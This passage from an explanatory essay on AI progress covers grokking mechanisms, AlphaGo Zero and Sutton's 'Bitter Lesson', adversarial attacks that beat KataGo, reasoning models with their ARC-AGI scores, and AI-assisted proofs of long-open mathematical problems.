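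A 12-hour clock shows why this works. Five hours after 9 o'clock, it is 2 o'clock. Each hour is a turn of 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. These add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock. Wrapping round needs no extra step, because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started.

The network does not store angles directly. It stores the cosine and sine of each angle, which give the position of the clock hand's tip, and combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

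cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

The cosines of 270° and 150° are 0 and −0.87, and their sines are −1 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.

The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The correct answer scores 1, but its neighbours on the clock score 0.87, which is too close. Adding another hand, which turns 150° for each hour, solves this problem because it also points to the correct answer but puts the neighbours far away.

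| Possible answer to 9 + 5 | Score from 30° hand | Score from 150° hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 or 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 or 6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 9 or 7 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

With 113 numbers, one slow clock hand would give the neighbours of the correct answer a score of more than 0.998. The network used five hands turning at different speeds.

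To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five rotations made the loss much worse, while removing everything except the five made it slightly better. They also replaced the outputs of 433 of the network's 512 hidden units with values from simple trigonometric formulas, and accuracy did not change.

### Gradual growth behind a sudden score

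Once they knew the mechanism, the researchers could look for it in copies of the network saved during training. They measured how much worse the network did on its training problems without the five rotations. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network was memorising and did not use the rotations. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it depended on them increasingly, but its loss on unseen problems hardly changed. The sudden improvement came between passes 9,400 and 14,000, after the mechanism had formed.

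The delay occurred because the memorised answers still interfered with the new method on unseen problems. Training included weight decay, a common rule that keeps shrinking parameters unless they help to lower the loss. The rotations solved every problem with smaller parameters than memorising needed, so weight decay gradually removed the memorised answers. Nanda's networks never grokked without weight decay or a similar restraint. However, Power's division network grokked without weight decay, so weight decay can't be the only cause.

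Networks trained on other tasks have learned related methods. In *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a network multiplies by turning multiplication into addition, as logarithms do. On a clock with seven numbers, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, because 9 and 81 leave remainders of 2 and 4 when divided by 7. Multiplying 2 by 4 means adding the powers to get 3⁶, which leaves a remainder of 1, as 8 does. Earlier researchers thought that networks multiplied in a messier way than they added, which the paper attributes to analysing multiplication with a tool suited to addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found both grokking and the same trigonometric identities in a network that produces its answers as images. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the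 training settings can produce a mechanism other than rotation for the same sums.

### Transitions without memorisation

Sudden learning can also happen when a network has nothing to memorise. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, gave a one-layer transformer new examples at every step. It read 16 numbers and had to copy the first, then add each later number to the one before it, wrapping round at 17. It soon learned to copy the first number, but the rest of its output was mostly repetition. Its loss barely fell for a long time, then dropped sharply.

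Gopalani and Hu measured how much of the network's attention went to the numbers it needed. This share rose gradually from near 0 to about 0.8, and much of the rise came before the drop in loss. The network learned sooner when they multiplied the attention on those numbers by ten from the start, and took longer when they reduced it. Starting training with the finished attention pattern removed the delay, but starting with the finished version of the network's other main layer did not. They also saw repetitive output, one symptom of the delay, early in the training of the Pythia models and of OLMo, another public language model, but this doesn't show that attention caused it there.

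Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a transition in a more natural task. They trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare's plays one character at a time, and repeated the training with five random seeds. They measured the average length of the real words it produced, the number of different real and invented words, and how evenly both kinds were spread through the text. They placed a transition between passes 230 and 250 through the data, with average word length rising from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, although the ordinary loss curve showed no jump.

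The change looks less abrupt in Hong and Hong's samples of text. Words such as "you" and "the" became well established only around pass 350, and the number of different real words kept growing quickly until about pass 400. They studied only the model's output, so their experiment shows a change in behaviour but can't identify a new mechanism.

### Longer training and larger models

Nearly all this evidence comes from following one network through training, while the dispute over emergent abilities was mostly about finished models of different sizes. Olsson and her co-authors also compared sizes, and found that adding a second layer made learning from context possible. Beyond that, size made little difference to their measure of this learning, and a two-layer model ended with about the same score as one with 13 billion parameters. The larger models predicted text better overall, but they gained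 most of their advantage within the first ten tokens of a passage.

Loss may connect the two kinds of growth. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) treats emergent abilities as transitions that happen during training, which fits the loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found. If a mechanism forms only once loss falls below a certain level, a small model might finish training above that level and a large one below it. A graph of finished models would then show a jump with size. Grokking experiments don't establish this for language models, because they repeat a small set of examples thousands of times, unlike the training of large language models. Barez and colleagues report that nobody has shown that the numerical results from grokking carry over.

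### Why researchers could take these networks apart

Reverse engineering worked on these networks because researchers could read every parameter, switch off any part and repeat any training run with one thing changed. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) calls its method "artificial optogenetics", after a technique that neuroscientists use to control neurons with light. The researchers cut the direct link between a small network's first-layer heads and its output at successive points in training. Early on, those heads contributed directly to the network's answers. By the end, cutting the link lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points, because induction heads in the second layer had taken over.

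Nanda and colleagues had access to the inside of their network, but they also knew exactly what it computed, which neuroscientists often don't know about the networks they study. Mathematicians had already worked out the trigonometry it used. Access alone isn't always enough, since neuroscientists' methods revealed little about a microprocessor even though all its parts could be inspected.

Nobody needed to know about the rotations to build the adding network. Reverse engineering succeeded in revealing them, but the network is also a clear case of a machine gaining a method that its builders had not understood or copied from a brain.

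### How far the methods reach in large models

By mid-2024, researchers had extended some of these methods to models with billions of parameters. A single unit in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the model's activity using a large list of simpler features, only a few at a time. The idea comes partly from sparse coding, which neuroscientists developed in the 1990s to explain cells in the visual cortex.

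Such a description can be misleading, because the second network may reproduce the model's activity without using the same method. Producing one can also take a lot of computing. Barez and colleagues report that one advanced version takes thousands of hours of chip time for a model with 9 billion parameters, and they consider it impractical for the largest models. Many recent models are harder to analyse because they send each token through a few of their hundreds of small subnetworks, which leaves researchers with many more possible pathways to trace. As of November 2026, researchers could use these methods to explain parts of what large models do, but many behaviours remained unexplained.

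Predicting a new ability from a model's internal workings is harder still. Nanda and colleagues could follow the growth of the five rotations only because they had already found them in the finished network, and nearly all later early warning signs were also found in hindsight. In 2024, Snell and colleagues forecast new abilities without identifying the mechanisms behind them. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear in weaker models than usual, and used the size of that shift to predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

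## Go programs that learned without human examples

GPT-3 learned to add and translate from text that people had written. In 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at the difficult board game Go without studying any human examples.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 × 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. A typical game has about 150 moves with about 250 choices at each, which gives roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games, too many for any computer to check.

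The first version of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. A stronger version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016. Both versions used one network to propose moves and another to estimate who would win. The network that proposed moves began by learning to predict the moves of human experts.

### How the program taught itself

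AlphaGo Zero started with random parameters and improved by playing against itself, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. A single network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate, between −1 and 1, of who will win. The program looks ahead with a tree search. Each step follows a line of moves to a position not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds the result to a running average for every move that led there.

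At each point along the line, the search follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Q is the average evaluation of the move so far, P is the probability the network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. T is the total number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The second part of the score is larger for moves that have a high probability and that the search has rarely tried.

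Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 tries. The network gave move A a probability of 0.5, and A has averaged 0.10 over 60 tries. It gave move B only 0.1, but B has averaged 0.20 over nine tries. A scores 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/61, or about 0.18, while B scores 0.20 + 0.1 × 10/10, or 0.30. The search therefore tries B next. If B keeps doing well, it will end up with most of the tries even though the network gave A a higher probability.

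After 1,600 such steps, the program chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one. Training then moves the network's probabilities towards those frequencies. If B received 70% of the tries, training pushes its probability from 10% towards 70%. Training also pushes the network's estimate of the winner towards the actual result, which counts as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The next search starts from better proposals and can find even better moves.

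### The Zero experiment

DeepMind gave the program the rules and the scoring system. The type of network came from image recognition, and its layout matched the grid of the board. Training used the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value.

In three days, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself, spending about 0.4 seconds on each move. After 36 hours, it overtook the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat that version 100–0, using four of Google's AI chips while the older program used 48. In a second run, a larger network trained for 40 days and 29 million games. It won 89 games out of 100 against AlphaGo Master, which had started from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

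To find out what human examples contributed, Silver and colleagues trained another network of the same design to predict expert moves. It played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. Imitating experts evidently helped more early in training than it did later.

The program's strength rose smoothly, even as it gained new abilities and its style of play changed a great deal. After three hours it greedily captured stones, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it was using basic ideas about territory and about which groups can survive. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play, then came to prefer previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn "ladders", chases that can run across the whole board, although people learn about them early on.

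Design mattered as well as computing power. The researchers trained four networks on the same set of games and found that a newer type of image-recognition network added over 600 points to the program's rating. Combining the two older networks into one added about 600 more. The earlier programs NeuroGo and RLGO also learned Go by self-play but reached only a weak amateur level.

### What calculation during play adds

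The ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent should win about three games in four.

| Program | Learned from human games | Searches during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, version that beat Fan Hui | Yes | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo, version that beat Lee Sedol | Yes | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Yes | 5,185 |
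| AlphaGo Zero, network alone | No | No | 3,055 |

The last two rows compare the same trained network with and without search. Five seconds of search per move added 2,130 Elo points. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program, although nobody has played enough games to check this. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) puts the full program's rating more than 1,500 points above the best human's.

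The network alone was nearly as strong as the version that beat Fan Hui, which searched using 176 graphics chips. Training had stored some of the results of earlier searches in the network's parameters, so it could find good moves without searching. Search therefore improved both the examples the network learned from during training and the moves the program chose in a game.

### One method for three games

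The same year, DeepMind applied nearly the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the new program, AlphaZero. It used 5,000 chips to generate games and 64 more to train the networks. After four hours of training, it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program whose designers had built in a great deal of human chess knowledge. When fully trained, it won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the rest.

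AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero made up for this by using its network to concentrate on promising moves. Go suits networks designed for images, because the same local pattern of stones usually means much the same thing anywhere on the board. Chess suits them less well, since pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the board in one move. AlphaZero's success at chess was therefore good evidence that its method did not depend on special features of Go.

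DeepMind used the same general learning method for each game but trained a separate network for each one. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well. In contrast, a person who takes up Go after years of chess at least has the habit of thinking ahead.

### How much came from the brain

Some of AlphaGo Zero's parts draw on brain research. Its network applies the same small filter all over the board, an idea that Silver and colleagues trace to the neocognitron, Kunihiko Fukushima's 1980 model of visual pattern recognition. They also cite a silicon circuit inspired by the cortex as a source for the network's units, which turn negative totals into zero. Learning from reward has roots in psychologists' studies of how animals learn by trial and error, and neuroscientists later linked it to the brain chemical dopamine.

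The rest looks very unlike a brain. The search keeps an exact count of every move it has tried, which no person could do for 1,600 lines of play. Someone who played five games a day for 50 years would play about 91,000 games, while AlphaGo Zero played 54 times as many in its first three days. Its sample efficiency, or how much it gained from each game, was therefore poor by human standards. DeepMind borrowed a few broad principles from the brain and made up for the program's slow learning by having it play millions of games quickly.

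### "The Bitter Lesson"

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning from reward), treated Go as one example of a pattern in 70 years of AI. He argued that researchers keep building their own knowledge into programs, which helps for a while, but then progress stalls and a general method that can use more computing power overtakes them. Computing keeps getting cheaper, so the general method's advantage grows. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computing power increases. He wrote that researchers in chess, speech recognition and computer vision had also wasted effort on programs that imitated how they believed people think.

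AlphaGo Zero fits this argument well, since DeepMind removed the human games and got a stronger program. Sutton also said that programmers should not build in ideas about space or symmetry, and AlphaGo Zero had both built in. AlphaZero made no use of Go's symmetry, yet it won 60 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. This supports Sutton only weakly, because AlphaZero's network also trained on twice as many positions.

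Sutton argued against copying what people know, which is different from copying how brains learn. He wanted programmers to build in methods of discovery, and a learning rule taken from animals could be one, so his lesson does not imply that reverse engineering the brain is useless. This is clear from Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, in which Sutton said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there" to understanding human intelligence.

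### Why Go may be a special case

Other researchers doubted that success at Go would carry over to ordinary life. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine in 2018 that games are "a very, very unusual thing". Go has fixed rules, so a program can work out exactly what position each move will lead to. A simulated game is as good as a real one, so a program can play millions of practice games using only computing time. Every game also has a clear winner, so the reward function is simple. A doctor can't predict exactly what a treatment will do, or try a thousand treatments on the same patient and start again each time, and people may disagree about which outcome was best.

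The psychologist Gary Marcus raised a different objection in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He argued that DeepMind had overstated its claim to have started from a blank slate, and that AI needs more built-in structure. The tree search is an example of such structure, because the program did not have to discover that looking ahead is useful. But the search contains no human opinions about good moves, so Marcus's objection does not refute DeepMind's central result.

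In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his former student Javed argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so a machine must keep learning from what happens to it. In their view, Go is a good example of learning from experience, but perfect simulation is not the way to extend that approach to everything else.

### Sutton against language models

Many AI developers cite "The Bitter Lesson" as a reason to build bigger language models, but Sutton is one of the best-known critics of those models. He told Patel that a language model learns what a person would say but has no goal against which to judge whether that was the right thing to say. A Go program's moves can be judged by whether they win the game. He conceded that language models use huge amounts of computing power, but said they also depend on huge amounts of human knowledge. He expected systems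 that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson.

Patel suggested that developers could start with a language model and then let it learn from experience. Sutton answered that starting with human knowledge had always turned out badly because researchers became attached to it. That seems too strong, since AlphaGo Master started from human games and still became far better than any person, even though AlphaGo Zero later beat it. Patel also pointed to models that had won gold medals at a mathematics olympiad after training with rewards. Sutton thought mathematics was closer to planning than to learning about the physical world. But similar training has since helped language models solve open problems in mathematics, so human text has not proved to be a dead end there.

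Sutton, the best-known advocate of general methods and more computing power, is also looking to biology for better designs. In July 2026 he left his employer to found Oak Lab. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of fundamentally new ideas. His laboratory aims to build a machine that learns continuously on about 20 watts, as the brain does. He also told the journalist 金 (2026), in *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿*, that people should distinguish intelligence from computing, and that he wanted to compute in a more brain-like way, with data staying in place instead of moving to and from a processor.

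### Beating a superhuman program with a simple trick

Strong Go programs turned out to have a surprising weakness. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. KataGo's parameters stayed fixed, so the attacking program could search for weaknesses over many games.

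The first attacker tricked KataGo into ending games too early. The researchers added a rule to prevent this and trained another attacker, which found a deeper flaw. This attacker lets KataGo form a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo could usually save the ring if it reacted in time, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

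This attacker won 97% of its games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined ten million, which can take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. So about 2,400 times as much search made KataGo less vulnerable but did not remove the weakness. Yet the attacker lost to human amateurs.

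People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it by studying the attacker's games and won more than 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a human professional almost unbeatable. Others have since beaten several leading Go programs in the same way.

### Attempts at repair

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions where the trick was already under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. But after more training against the improved KataGo, the attacker won 47% of its games with a slightly different ring.

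In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two others. By May 2024, KataGo had practised on many more such positions, but a new attacker won 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The researchers then ran nine rounds in which KataGo learned to resist an attacker and the attacker learned to beat it again. The final version of KataGo defeated all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games when KataGo examined the same number of positions per move. Finally, they replaced the image-recognition network with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and this version lost 78% of games to a retrained attacker.

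The transformer result makes it unlikely that one kind of architecture is the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play instead. A program that practises only against itself meets an opponent with the same weaknesses, so neither side gains much from building such rings or learning to attack them. If they are right, self-play let Go programs learn without human examples but also left them without some experience that human opponents could have provided.

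### Superhuman play without a beginner's understanding

People easily grasp the danger of the ring, and a player who knows the trick can explain to a novice how to stop it. KataGo failed to learn a general defence even from thousands of relevant games. Each repaired version could stop the rings it had practised against but failed against others that look almost the same to a person. High ratings did not reveal this weakness because they measure results against the usual opponents, none of which played this way.

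The comparison is a little unfair because nobody can freeze a human player's brain and train an attacker against it for millions of games. People may have blind spots that nobody has found. Still, the attacks show that a program can far exceed human performance without having the concepts that people use. This may not matter to someone who only needs a strong opponent, but it matters much more to someone who wants to trust the program in unfamiliar situations. The experiments with extra search suggest that more computing power alone may not be enough to make it reliable in those situations.

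The failures do not show that engineers must copy the brain. Tseng and colleagues propose training programs against a wider variety of opponents, or letting them update themselves as attackers change their methods. The second proposal is close to Sutton's demand for machines that keep learning. KataGo's parameters stay fixed while it plays, so it can lose the same way repeatedly. A person who lost a ring of stones would probably watch for the same attack in the next game.

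## Reasoning models and the solution of open mathematical problems

AlphaGo Zero could learn without human examples because every game of Go has a clear winner. Many problems in mathematics and programming similarly have answers that a computer can check. In 2024 AI companies began using such problems to train "reasoning models", language models that work through a question at length before answering. By 2026 these models were solving problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

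### Rewards for correct answers

OpenAI released the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME, an exam that helps select the US mathematics olympiad team. GPT-4o, an ordinary OpenAI language model, solved 12%. OpenAI published little about how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

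DeepSeek started with a language model that had already learned to predict text. The model wrote 16 solutions to each training problem. A program checked the final answers, but nobody marked the individual steps. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The average reward is 0.25, so each correct solution is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The learning algorithm then makes the model slightly more likely to write the correct solutions and slightly less likely to write the wrong ones.

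If all 16 solutions are wrong, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a model that sometimes succeeds, which is why DeepSeek began with one that had already been trained on a vast amount of human writing. AlphaGo Zero could start from random play because one side wins every game, however badly both sides play.

DeepSeek's simplest version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 71.0% on the AIME during this training. Its solutions also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, without any instruction to write more. The model kept the same number of parameters, and the new training took about 100,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of the original training's total, so scale alone can't explain the improvement.

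Training with rewards may mostly have made an existing ability more reliable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models up to hundreds of attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. By this measure, the original models did as well as the versions trained with rewards, and often better. A model that is right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts, but a user who can't tell which answer is right gains little from that. The team also tested much smaller models than the leading ones, with less training on rewards, so the result may not hold for the models of 2026.

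### More calculation for each question

A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes. If it has to answer immediately, it gets one pass through its layers to find the answer. Writing out intermediate steps gives it more passes and lets it use earlier results, much as a person does when working out long multiplication on paper.

Longer reasoning adds compute when a model answers a question, rather than when it is trained. At two FLOP per parameter for each token it writes, a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters needs 4 × 10¹³ FLOP for a 200-token answer and 4 × 10¹⁵ for a 20,000-token answer. Training it on 2 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as 300 million of the long answers. A developer who uses ten times as much compute for training does so once and improves even the short answers. Letting the existing model write a hundred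 times as much requires no new training, but it uses the extra compute again for every question.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) cites an estimate that switching to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in compute for the original training. But longer reasoning has limits, as extra search did for KataGo. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model's score typically levels off as its reasoning time increases.

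### Three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC Prize foundation runs a series of tests that François Chollet began when he was a researcher at Google. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can make a system skilled by training it on enough data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each puzzle in his test shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, such as filling in enclosed shapes, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The rules differ from puzzle to puzzle, so memorising old solutions helps little.

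For years, making language models larger did little to improve their scores on ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test. GPT-3 scored 0%, and GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and it reached 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had included many of the public practice puzzles in o3's training, which may have helped. Even so, the sudden improvement came with a new kind of training.

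The foundation released a harder version in March 2025. GPT-5 scored 9.9% on it that August, according to AI Stats' *ARC-AGI-2*. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 89.2%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple games that come without instructions, so players have to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models* reported that people solved the games reliably while the leading models all scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Results* shows that the models' scores soon rose.

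| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 5 November | Inkling 2 Small | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
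| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

Scoring may explain part of the jump on ARC-AGI-3. The score depends on how many actions a player takes, so a model that wins only after many wasted moves gets little credit. Still, Astra, the strongest version of GPT-6, was efficient as well as successful. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI.

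Astra's result also depended heavily on the software that connected it to the games. With the standard software, Astra kept only the notes it chose to write, and it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the setting for reasoning effort. Other software preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. With this software, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% across effort settings, so the amount of reasoning mattered much less once the model could keep its earlier work. Better memory outside the network improved the score more than extra reasoning alone, and at lower cost.

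Scores on questions that test expert knowledge have risen similarly. In January 2025, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) found that no model scored above 8% on the full set of questions in *Humanity's Last Exam*, written by experts in many subjects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2. The starting score was artificially low because the organisers had removed questions that models of the time could answer. Fable 5.2 also had tools, so the two scores aren't fully comparable.

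### Points exactly one unit apart

Tests with known answers can't show whether a model can discover something new. A result from May 2026 gives better evidence. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*.

A better arrangement uses a grid with closer spacing. By Pythagoras's theorem, two grid points are 5 steps apart if they differ by 5 in one direction, or by 3 in one and 4 in the other. Each point away from the edges therefore has 12 neighbours at distance 5, and shrinking the grid until 5 steps make one unit gives about 6*n* pairs. Using a distance of √325 steps instead gives each such point 24 neighbours, and about 12*n* pairs in total, because 325 is 1² + 18², 6² + 17² and 10² + 15².

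As the number of points grows, one can use distances with more such combinations. Erdős used this to show that the number of pairs can reach *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*), where *C* is a constant. The extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the total grows only slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement could produce fundamentally more pairs, and most mathematicians believed him.

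An internal OpenAI model proved Erdős wrong by constructing, for infinitely many values of *n*, arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Erdős had thought the exponent must fall towards 1 as *n* grows. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. This is a tiny improvement for ordinary numbers of points, since *n*^0.014 reaches 2 only when *n* is about 3 × 10²¹. The largest possible exponent is still unknown, though mathematicians have known since 1984 that it can't exceed 4/3.

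Erdős's grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i* is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries create many more unit distances. It used Golod–Shafarevich theory, a part of algebraic number theory dating from the 1960s, to show that suitable systems exist. Specialists knew this theory well, but its connection with distances between points surprised them.

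OpenAI (2026) stated that its general-purpose reasoning model had no special training for mathematics and no added program to search through proof strategies. The company had tested it on a collection of Erdős's problems. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the result the first produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself, according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026).

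### Persistence and original ideas

Mathematicians disagreed about how original the proof was. Arul Shankar, a number theorist, thought it showed that AI models can have ingenious ideas of their own. But Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Several experts whom OpenAI consulted said that proving Erdős right would probably have required deeper insights than finding a counterexample did.

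Jacob Tsimerman, another Toronto mathematician, thought AI's advantage went beyond trying every known method, because a model can pursue a difficult line of argument for longer without being overwhelmed. Calculation is therefore part of the explanation, but the result also required an unusual choice of method and tools that people had invented. Krakauer and his co-authors wanted evidence that a machine can use one idea in many places. Applying number theory to a problem about distances is closer to such evidence than any exam score.

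The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, was a far more famous problem. It says that the number of primes up to *x* differs from a standard estimate by little more than the square root of *x*, at most. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved it. Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). By the next day, independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof-checking programs. Within a week, Anthropic had used Claude to shorten it to 76,000 lines, according to *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

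This proof is weaker evidence than the unit distance result of what a model can do alone. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. But it is hard to maintain that language models can only repeat what people have already worked out when one has helped solve a problem this old.

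Nobody outside the companies can determine precisely how much computing power and better methods each contributed to these models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes that model to research and large investments in the original training, reinforcement learning and alignment (work to make a model behave as its developers intend). Computing power was also growing quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that the AI computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

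### Ideas that work better at scale

Researchers can separate the effects of compute and methods more easily in older models. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of models and estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of performance about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Over roughly the same period, developers increased compute about ten-million-fold, which is seven powers of ten, compared with a little over four from better algorithms.

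Gundlach and his co-authors tried to identify the inventions behind the 22,000-fold saving. They took a small modern transformer, replaced its improvements one at a time with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements each saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes they tested, including the switch to transformers from an older type of network called the LSTM, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Even with generous estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

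The rest of the saving seems to appear only in larger models. When Gundlach's team compared transformers and LSTMs, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a low performance target and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The transformer's advantage grew because its loss fell faster as compute increased.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that, under a scaling law, the gap between a model's loss and the lowest possible loss is 1/*C*^(1/4) for an old design and 2/*C*^(1/2) for a new one, where *C* is compute as a multiple of the amount used in a small trial run.

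| Compute, *C* | Gap, old design | Gap, new design | Compute the old design needs to match the new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/16 |
| 16 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 4,096 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 6,250,000 |

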